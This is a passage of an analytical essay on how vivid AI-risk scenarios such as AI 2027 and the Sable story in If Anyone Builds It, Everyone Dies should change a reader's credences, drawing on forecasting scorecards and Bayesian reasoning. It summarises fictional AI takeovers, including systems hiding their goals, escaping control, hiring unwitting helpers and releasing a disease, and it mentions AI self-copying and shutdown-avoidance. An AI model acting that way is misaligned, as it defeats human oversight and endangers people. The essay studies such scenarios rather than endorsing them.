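Barrett and Baum's tree sets out many routes to a catastrophe without telling a story about any of them. Other writers on AI risk follow one route from beginning to end, with dates, companies and characters, as in the story that raised the reader's estimate from 2 to 10 in 100. They have various purposes, and a scenario that suits one may be bad for another.

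### What a scenario can be for

Some people tell a story to show that something could happen. If someone doubts that a computer program could affect anything outside a computer, it may help to describe a program that earns money online and pays people to build things for it. Every step of such a story has to be possible, but the story doesn't have to be likely.

A scenario can also make a forecast testable, because each detail gives critics something to check, even though the details together make the whole story less probable. For example, a prediction that a company's annual revenue will reach $18 billion by the end of 2025 is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will change the world enormously.

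Planners use scenarios to find weak points in a plan. A bank supervisor might ask her staff what they would do if depositors started withdrawing money on a Friday evening, and discover that nobody has the authority to arrange an emergency loan before Monday. She should fix this even if a run on a Friday is unlikely. In an October 2025 post titled "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy", the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for similar tests of AI policy proposals.

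Finally, people tell stories to persuade, and a false story can change an audience's mind as well as a true one can.

### Warnings from people who worry about AI

Some of the clearest warnings about vivid scenarios come from people who think the danger from AI is real. In *Existential Risks* (2002), an early survey of the ways humanity could come to a premature end, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "good-story bias". He argued that people get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so they tend to find a scenario realistic if it would make a good story. Humanity dying out suddenly and without warning may be much more probable than heroes fighting off robots or monsters, but films rarely show it because it would be dull to watch. Bostrom suggested that people should give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

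Bostrom thought this correction might raise the total probability of catastrophe, because some boring hypotheses are catastrophes too. For example, a machine uprising makes a better story than a world in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, or one in which AI turns out to be useful and harmless. Good-story bias is a reason to move some credence away from the uprising, but it doesn't determine how to divide that credence between the other two.

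Eliezer Yudkowsky published two related warnings in 2007. In *Burdensome Details* he applied the conjunction fallacy to predictions about technology, and advised readers to treat each added detail as a burden and ask separately how anyone could know it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often talked about *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if these films were past cases. A screenwriter has to pick one outcome and show it, while a forecaster can spread her credence over several outcomes or say that she doesn't know. Yudkowsky also worried that a film can shape people's thinking even when they know it is fiction.

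### How the forecasters wrote AI 2027

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents and uses them to speed up its own research. By 2027 the agents are good enough to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. China steals the leading system, and both countries cut corners on safety to win the race.

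The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarises the possibilities in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. If the systems have the wrong goals, they could move against humans as early as 2030. If they have the right goals, power goes by default to a small group of technology company owners and American officials.

The forecasters wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then threw it away and wrote it again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and that they added the more hopeful one after finishing the first. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of those involved in a situation, and on comments from more than 100 people.

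This procedure is better than starting from a takeover and inventing events that lead to it. The exercises also resemble repeated runs of a mental simulation, but someone who reads the finished story sees only one run, which branches near the end.

The forecasters based the part of the scenario up to the end of 2026 mainly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They describe the later part as much less predictable, because by then AI systems are speeding up AI research. They think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

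In an interview with Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo answered the criticism that *AI 2027* is just science fiction. He said most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would actually happen. He added that Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it more engaging, but the events remained the group's best guess. If so, the rewriting may well have changed how probable the events feel to readers without changing how probable they are.

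### Why they wrote one story, and how likely they thought it was

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a single concrete story for several reasons. Writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought a possibility was. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan. They also wanted to make claims that people could check years later, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Alexander hoped the story would either make their timeline "feel plausible" or get people to explain in detail why they disagreed. The first hope is about persuasion, and a reader who comes to feel that the timeline is plausible may not have learned anything about how likely it is.

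The forecasters chose 2027 because it was their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single most likely year, but they did not think the story would probably come true on schedule. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives 2027 a probability of 0.20, 2028 a probability of 0.15, 2029 of 0.12 and 2030 of 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.43 over later years or never. Her modal year is 2027 and her median is 2030, and she thinks AGI is four times as likely not to arrive in 2027 as to arrive then.

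Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Alexander suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means the forecasters gave events about a 1 in 5 chance of moving at least that fast. That estimate covers only the speed, so the probability of the whole story, with the theft, the arms race and either ending, must be far lower.

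Writing a story by choosing the most likely event at each step can also make its events happen too quickly. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a long delay. At every stage, the most likely outcome is no long delay, so the story contains none. But the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A careful author can allow for delays when she states her forecast, but her story will still leave them out.

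The group's main evidence that its method works is an earlier scenario. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he anticipated American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that had not appeared when Alexander reviewed the scenario in 2025. This is a good record and a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but it is a single scenario, and people noticed it partly because it turned out well. To judge the method, one would also want to know how many other detailed scenarios from 2021 did badly.

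### The argument over the timelines model

Along with the story, the group published a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. It relied partly on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that an AI system can complete at a given rate of success. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, is limited:

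T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, regardless of where it starts. This is true for a system that can do one-minute tasks today and for one that can do one-day tasks, as long as the first doubling takes five months.

The pseudonymous critic titotal, among others, made this point in June 2025 and argued that the evidence gave little support for such a curve. The choice of curve matters a great deal, because someone who does not already expect progress to speed up has no reason to accept a model that assumes it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the forecast, also disagreed with its conclusion and expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

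In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that an uncertain model is worth using because people can't avoid making decisions that depend on timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to pay now for a benefit that comes over several decades, so even a 10 per cent chance that AI transforms the world before she graduates could matter. This is a good argument for making an estimate, but it doesn't show that this model's estimate is good.

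The group later changed its approach. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer. Lifland added that he had never fully trusted the original model, which gave December 2028 for superhuman programmers. His own median had been 2030.

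### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published a different view in the same month as the scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A new method can spread through research laboratories in weeks, but hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work before they can rely on it, and they have good reasons to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give a system much more power over the world.

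The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". The forecasters argued that people were already adopting AI unusually fast, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. In their scenario, the crucial acceleration happens inside an AI company, which can use its own systems for research long before hospitals adopt them. So slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though it could limit what the resulting systems could do outside the company.

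Later that year the two groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built systems that could do nearly everything people do, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether and when such systems will arrive and how quickly they could then act on the world. Bostrom's warning applies here because decades of gradual adoption make a much less compelling story than a race between superpowers, so a reader who has seen both views may remember only the race as a sequence of events.

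### Keeping score

In February 2026 the forecasters compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
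| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best programming score was 72 per cent when the scenario appeared, so it rose by 2.5 points rather than the 13 the forecasters had expected. They slightly underestimated revenue. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 were accurate, although the forecasters admit that some were already true when they wrote them.

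The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concerned computing power. The forecasters thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged within categories first and got between 58 and 66 per cent. One objection, published on the blog Second Thoughts, is that even 65 per cent is too generous, because it mostly reflects things like test scores and the construction of data centres. By the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. According to a reply on the same page, company revenue is a better sign of practical value and has since exceeded what the scenario predicted.

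At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 21 months away when the scenario appeared, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The forecasters expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved the events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

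In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and used 75 per cent as a single figure. Part of the rise may come from their dropping old predictions from the count, including those about test scores in mid-2025. They also reported some misses. China's government had not merged its AI companies into one project, as it begins to do in the scenario's account of mid-2026, and the leading American companies' security was weaker than OpenBrain's.

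After spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of so large a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

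All the forecasters now think an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence for this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted that evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only one possibility.

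Ramez Naam gets a very different measurement in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside two AI companies to work out the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. His figures are about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for vague instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast overestimates these lengths by a factor of more than 100.

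Naam acknowledges that the forecasters had expected a gap between test tasks and real work. If task lengths doubled every four months, a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of a little over two years. But he also finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that from June to October 2026, so the gap was widening. By the end of 2026, one could describe the world as ahead of the scenario or far behind it, depending on what one measured.

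The forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update moved the group's forecasts earlier again. The story was equally vivid throughout, so its vividness cannot explain these changes.

### Why a matching pace doesn't confirm the ending

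*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which humans lose control and one in which they keep it. The endings share everything before the fork, so correct predictions about 2025 and 2026 can help readers estimate when the fork will come, but not which ending is more likely to follow.

The early predictions, even if correct, are weak evidence for the scenario over some of its rivals. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology can also expect higher test scores, larger data centres and growing revenue. She disagrees with the scenario about what happens when AI starts to automate AI research, and about how quickly the results spread. METR's estimate is much more direct evidence on the first question than the revenue figures are. If the estimate is right, AI can speed up AI research substantially, as the scenario requires, but the speed-up might not keep growing until it produces superintelligence.

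In the most important step of the story, the systems turn out to have goals of their own and hide them. A company's revenue is almost no evidence of whether that will happen. Evidence would have to come from studies of how AI systems behave, especially when they have a chance to deceive the people who supervise them. Someone who feels that the takeover is coming true because the data centres are on schedule is treating evidence for the testable part of the story as evidence for the rest.

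A match between predictions and events can still reasonably change some credences. If events are moving at nearly the predicted speed, the fork could come soon, and people who thought they had 20 years to prepare for it should reconsider. A match also gives some reason to trust the forecasters' judgment on related questions, though more on questions similar to those they got right than on what goals superhuman systems would have.

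### Yudkowsky and Soares's story

In September 2025, Yudkowsky, who had warned against burdensome details, published a detailed AI takeover story. It appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes the company's control, obtains money and human helpers, and eventually causes the release of an engineered disease that gives people cancer. Desperate for cures, people hand over more and more computing power to AI, and humanity dies out.

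Yudkowsky and Soares tell their story to make an abstract argument concrete and to show one way a machine that starts out as software could defeat humanity. They say it is not a prediction of how events would go. They are confident only about the ending, and they compare this to chess. Someone playing against the best chess program can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does, but she can predict that she will lose.

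This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier warnings. If nearly every route from superhuman AI leads to extinction, the probability of extinction is high even though each particular story is extremely improbable. But that estimate depends on the claim that nearly every route ends in extinction, and the story adds almost nothing to it. In chess, the evidence for the equivalent claim is a long record of games that people have lost to programs. No such record exists for contests between humanity and superhuman AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on general arguments, such as the argument that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended. A reader who finds those arguments weak should not change their mind because Sable's plan was clever.

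The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk by listing stories in which humanity survives. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, people might ban its development, engineers might succeed in giving it suitable goals, or people might detect and disable any system that goes wrong. The risk is the product of the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each probability is 0.7, the risk is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

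The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete. For example, well-behaved AI systems might restrain the dangerous ones. If this fifth story also has a 0.7 chance of failing, the risk falls to about 0.17. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method therefore gives only an upper limit on the risk, but doubt that the limit is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for her to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. She usually won't have a reason that isn't on the list.

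The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of friends missing parties and none of surviving superhuman AI. Still, with this method it is clear whether an omission makes the estimate too high or too low. Someone who forgets a way to survive will overestimate the risk, and someone who adds up ways to die and forgets one will underestimate it. A single takeover story gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk until someone assigns it a probability.

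### What AI-risk stories do to readers

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of stories about AI risks that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The researchers used ChatGPT to draft short stories in June 2023 and then edited them. The topics included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that described the scale of the problem in statistics. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

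Both kinds of story increased concern, but stories about individuals increased it slightly more. People also rated those stories as more vivid, and differences in vividness accounted for most of the effect. (One chart caption reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.) But the researchers did not vary vividness separately from the kind of victim, so people who were more worried for some other reason may have called the story more vivid.

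The study measured how concerned people were, not how likely they thought the events were. Someone who realises how bad an event would be can become more worried about it without thinking it more likely. Most of the stories also drew on news reports of harms that had already occurred, so whether such harms could happen was not in question. The exception, a story about a nerve agent designed by AI, was set in the future and was the most compelling.

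*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote stories about their own lives with the help of AI. The topics were cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so AI was the storytelling tool, not the danger. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, some participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, with AI suggestions that fitted their circumstances. Others either read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design.

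The main outcome was psychological closeness, or how near a risk feels to one's own life. Writing a personal story increased closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite security, compared with reading a ready-made story. Compared with writing about something unrelated, it increased closeness by 0.80 and 0.90. The effect on policy support varied more between the two topics. Compared with reading the ready-made story, writing a personal one raised support by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

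None of the questions were about how likely the event was. One of the two closeness items for science funding was about whether people could clearly imagine how cuts might affect them, so the result partly confirms that people find an event easier to imagine after spending six minutes imagining it. Earlier experiments suggest that this ease can make people judge an event more likely, but these two experiments did not test this.

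Still, about a third of the positive comments on the satellite stories described learning how much people depend on satellites, for card payments among other things. That dependence affects how much damage an attack would do, so learning about it could justifiably change how much someone is willing to spend on protection, even if her estimate of an attack's likelihood stayed the same.

The 14-month wait made the story feel real to some people, while others thought it was absurdly long. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". So adding a detail doesn't always make a story more convincing, because it also gives readers something specific to reject.

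### What forecasters did with each other's arguments

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records on other questions. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, exchanged arguments and looked for the sources of their disagreement. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The main outcome was the participants' credences, and the table shows each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

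| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The groups moved slightly towards each other but remained more than a hundredfold apart. This suggests that the reader's fivefold jump in one evening is unlike what happens when informed people examine the other side's case for weeks. It doesn't show that stories have no effect on credences, since the participants exchanged arguments of every kind, and nobody assigned some of them a vivid scenario and others a dry summary. The participants had also thought about the subject for longer than most readers, which may have made them harder to influence.

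The two groups disagreed much less about the next few years of AI than about later developments, so both could have seen *AI 2027*'s early predictions come true without changing their minds about its ending. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds most. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning whether evaluators had found this would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

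## When a scenario should change a credence

We need to know how much a story should count before we can judge whether the reader of the AI story moved too far when he raised his credence from 2% to 10%. This is easiest to see with an ideal reasoner, someone who has already thought of every hypothesis, given each a credence, and drawn every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. Nobody can remind her of anything, but she can still learn from the fact that somebody found a story to tell, if that was more likely to happen in one kind of world than in another.

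### What an ideal reasoner learns from a story

Suppose a museum owner has a credence of 10 per cent that there is a workable way to get a painting out of the building unnoticed. She hires a consultant to look for a route and report honestly. If a workable route exists, there is an 80 per cent chance that he will report a convincing route. If none exists, there is still a 40 per cent chance that he will, because his route may depend on an assumption that neither of them knows is false, such as that a fire door opens when it has in fact rusted shut.

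Bayes' rule says how his report should change her credence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. She multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given the hypothesis) / P(evidence given its negation)

If the consultant finds a convincing route, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. Her odds become 2 to 9, and her credence rises to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If he finds nothing, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or a third. Her odds become 1 to 27, and her credence falls to 1/28, or about 3.6 per cent.

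Even after a successful search, then, she should think there is probably no workable route. Her credence in a theft should be even lower. Suppose thieves would have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the painting this year if there were a workable route, and no chance otherwise. Her credence in a theft then rises only from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent.

Now suppose a novelist sets a robbery in her museum. He can invent a corrupt guard or a forgotten tunnel, so he would have written an equally convincing robbery whether or not a workable route exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her credence should stay at 10 per cent, however exciting the book is. The book would be some evidence if he had tested his plot against the real building and would have dropped it on meeting a real obstacle, because a search for a route is informative only if it could have failed.

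The reader's move from 2 to 10 in 100 requires a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. An ideal reasoner would make that move only if a story like the one he read were more than five times as likely to appear in a world heading for an AI takeover as in a world that isn't. That is hard to believe of a novel, or even of a scenario like *AI 2027*, which was meant to follow the most likely course of events, because careful people could hold the same beliefs about AI and write the same ending in either world.

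### The stories that nobody passes on

How the story reached her also matters. Suppose the owner hires five consultants who search independently, and an assistant hands her one convincing route. Her conclusion should depend on what she knows about the other four consultants. In each case in the table, her starting credence is 10 per cent.

| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
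| The only consultant she hired found a route | 2 | 18% |
| At least one of five found a route | 1.08 | 11% |
| Exactly four of five found a route | 5.3 | 37% |
| Exactly one of five found a route | 0.025 | 0.3% |

The route on her desk could be the same, word for word, in every row. If she hears only that somebody found one, she learns almost nothing, because one of five people was very likely to come up with something convincing anyway. If she hears that the other four failed, the route should make her much less worried than before. (These figures assume that the consultants do not share their mistakes. Five people who work from the same wrong floor plan are closer to one consultant than to five.)

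Many people have tried to describe how AI could take control, but readers usually see only the finished scenarios because those who gave up halfway rarely publish the attempt. With enough writers, somebody will produce a convincing story for almost any ending, so the existence of one is little evidence that the ending is likely.

People can also choose which possibilities to mention. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness*, a technical post about agents that revise their starting credences when they think of something new, notes that others might exploit this openness. A defence lawyer does something similar when he names three other people who had a key to the house. All three may be real possibilities, but he will not mention possibilities that count against his client. Jurors who consider only what he raises will reach the conclusion he wants, even though he has told them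 nothing false.

### Possibilities that one had not considered

Unlike the museum's owner, real readers have not thought of everything. Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not thought of before, and even Kinberg and Levy grant that imagination can help with this. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the term broadly enough to include coming to consider something one had merely overlooked, such as one's health when choosing a career.

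Bayes' rule does not cover a scenario that adds a new possibility, because it only moves credence among possibilities already on the list. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for adding to the list, under which the old possibilities keep the same ratios to one another. Suppose someone going to the cinema thinks the film is 60 per cent likely to be a thriller and 40 per cent likely to be a comedy, and then remembers that it could be a drama. If she gives drama 20 per cent, thriller falls to 48 and comedy to 32, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

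The rule doesn't tell her to give a drama 20 per cent rather than 2. So it cannot tell the reader how far to move, but it does show what his move commits him to. Say the story describes a kind of takeover that he had never considered, and he gives it a credence of x. His total credence in a takeover becomes

0.02 × (1 − x) + x

This reaches 0.10 when x is about 0.08, so he would need a reason to give the new kind of takeover about four times the probability he had given all the other kinds together.

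A new possibility can also change the ratios between credences in old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. Since a party would explain what he saw, an affair now seems less likely to him relative to the two simply being good friends. This change does not seem irrational.

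A defender of the rule could say that the man already had all the information and had reasoned carelessly. Steele and Stefánsson reply to a similar objection that a person may have most of what she needs for an inference and still be unable to make it until a new idea supplies the missing link. They conclude that there is no general rule of this kind for which credences to leave alone. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks we should separate two stages, in which a person first revises her view of what is possible and only then extends her beliefs to the new possibilities.

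Before deciding how much credence to give the route in a scenario, readers should ask whether they have already counted it. A takeover that begins with AI systems earning money online may be a kind they had never counted, or it may be one version of "AI systems gain control of companies", which they had. If they had already counted it, and their total credence in a takeover was 2 in 100, the total should stay the same.

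A careful person also reserves some credence for outcomes she has not thought of. In the 1920s Australians released a moth to destroy the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The moth worked, but some other species introduced to control pests did harm that nobody had planned for. Someone considering a new release could reasonably allow for an unforeseen harm without being able to name it.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection for such cases. If a person expects to change only by becoming aware of more possibilities, her credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have afterwards. So a newcomer who suspects that experts know of routes to a takeover that he hasn't heard of should already allow for them in his credence. A story about one of these routes should then raise his credence only if the route is more plausible than he had allowed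 for, and should lower it if the route is less plausible. The principle does not apply if something else will interfere with the person's judgment, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that transforms her whole outlook. Reading a frightening book might interfere in a milder way.

### Consequences of what one already believed

People can also learn by working out what follows from their own beliefs, as Madelyn did with her soup. Someone might guess that the chance of two people in a room of 23 sharing a birthday is 5 per cent. If she believes that all dates are equally likely and that the birthdays are independent, her beliefs already imply a chance of about 51 per cent. When she does the calculation, she is right to raise her estimate tenfold, though she has learned nothing new about the people in the room.

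Standard Bayesian theory has trouble with this because its ideal reasoner never has anything left to work out. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, in 1980 with a case from physics. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Yet if they were already certain of the orbit, it could not raise their credence in anything, because P(H given E) equals P(H) when P(E) = 1.

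Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that physicists learned that the theory entails the orbit, rather than learning about the orbit itself. A person who is not logically perfect can be unsure whether one claim follows from another, so she can have a credence that it does and update when she finds out. Garber showed that such a discovery can raise a credence in the theory, but his account does not determine by how much. It also fits poorly when a student hears of general relativity and its success with Mercury in the same lecture, since she had no earlier credence in the theory for the discovery to raise.

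A scenario can reveal a consequence of someone's beliefs in the same way. Suppose a depositor is 90 per cent sure that her bank has lent most of its money to one property developer. She thinks that if it has, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of going bankrupt this year, and the bank would fail as a result. Yet if asked, she says that her bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. A short story about the developer's bankruptcy might make her notice that her beliefs imply a chance of at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

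The story does not settle which number she should change. She may raise the 5 to 72, or she may realise that she had never thought seriously about the developer and that 80 was a careless guess. The size of a justified change depends on how well supported the premises are, and it can be very large. But she must have held those premises, for reasons of her own, before she read the story. If the story also persuaded her that the developer was in trouble, we still need to ask how its author knew that.

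### When "there is no way this could happen" turns out to be false

Sometimes a low credence rests mainly on one premise. Suppose the reader was 90 per cent sure that software cannot act in the physical world unless people knowingly help it, and thought a takeover impossible if so. He put the chance of a takeover at 20 per cent if he was wrong about that premise. His overall credence was therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 in 100.

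In the story, the systems hire people online who don't know whom they are working for. He looks for a flaw in this step, finds none, and cuts his confidence in the premise from 90 to 50 per cent. His credence in a takeover should now be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so on these numbers the change that looked suspicious was correct.

A story is well suited to this, because one good counterexample refutes "there is no way". But the 20 per cent came from his other beliefs about AI, not from the story, so even if he abandoned the premise completely, his credence should have stopped at 20 per cent. Any other reasons he had for doubt, such as a belief that people would notice in time, still count after the premise has gone. And if he made up the 20 per cent after finishing the book, the calculation only restates the feeling he already had.

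In the extreme case, a person is certain of the premise and gives the event no chance, so ordinary evidence cannot change her mind. In a working-paper version of their article, Karni and Vierø count the discovery of a new link between an action and a result as a form of awareness growth. Such a discovery can require her to consider an event she had ruled out, but it does not settle how much credence the event deserves.

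People do not always notice which premise they are relying on. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that people used to dismiss arguments about AI by saying that developers would have to get billions of dollars of computing power "magically". This objection depended entirely on the premise that developers could not get it by ordinary means, but companies then raised the money in ordinary ways. Anyone who had dismissed the arguments for that reason alone had to reconsider them.

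### Changes that one can see coming

In 2023 Carlsmith, whose six premises had given a risk of about 5 per cent, wrote an essay about a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. When a company releases a new AI model, many people who had not been worried about AI try it and become worried. He argued that if they had expected a model that good, they should have been worried already.

His argument applies the same rule as Awareness Reflection to new evidence. A person's credence now should equal the average of the credences she may have later, each weighted by its probability. The museum's owner follows this rule. Before the consultant reports, there is a 44 per cent chance that her credence will move to 18 per cent and a 56 per cent chance that it will move to 3.6 per cent. The weighted average is 10 per cent, which is her current credence.

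The rule allows a person to predict which way her credence will change. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election should expect the morning paper to make her surer. Her credence will very likely rise slightly, and the small chance that it will fall to zero balances this.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, he will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. His credence in catastrophe today should therefore be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 per cent. But he may say 10 per cent because the model is a long way off and does not feel real. If he trusts the judgment he will have when he encounters the model, he should raise his credence to 42 per cent now.

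The rule also limits how often large rises can happen. A person should give at most a 1 in 2 chance to her credence ever doubling, and at most a 1 in 10 chance to its ever becoming ten times as high, since otherwise the average of her later credences would exceed her present one. The reader, whose credence was 2 in 100 at breakfast, should have been at least 80 per cent sure then that it would not be 10 in 100 by bedtime. If he already expected any gripping takeover story to have this effect, then the 2 was too low or the 10 is too high, and in either case reading the story was not itself a reason for the rise.

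Carlsmith explains the pattern by distinguishing what a person believes on reflection from what she believes in her gut. He had long accepted the arguments about AI, but in his gut he still expected normality. He had also been confident that he would one day see fairly clever artificial characters living in a simulated town. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 such characters, who organised a Valentine's Day party among themselves. He then felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation himself, although on reflection he had already expected almost everything in the paper.

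He found a similar fault in his 5 per cent estimate. He had given 65 per cent to people developing the relevant kind of AI by 2070, so the two figures implied a risk of only about 8 per cent if they did. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than an 8 per cent risk would warrant. Imagining this helped him notice that two of his own numbers did not fit together, so he learned a consequence of what he already believed.

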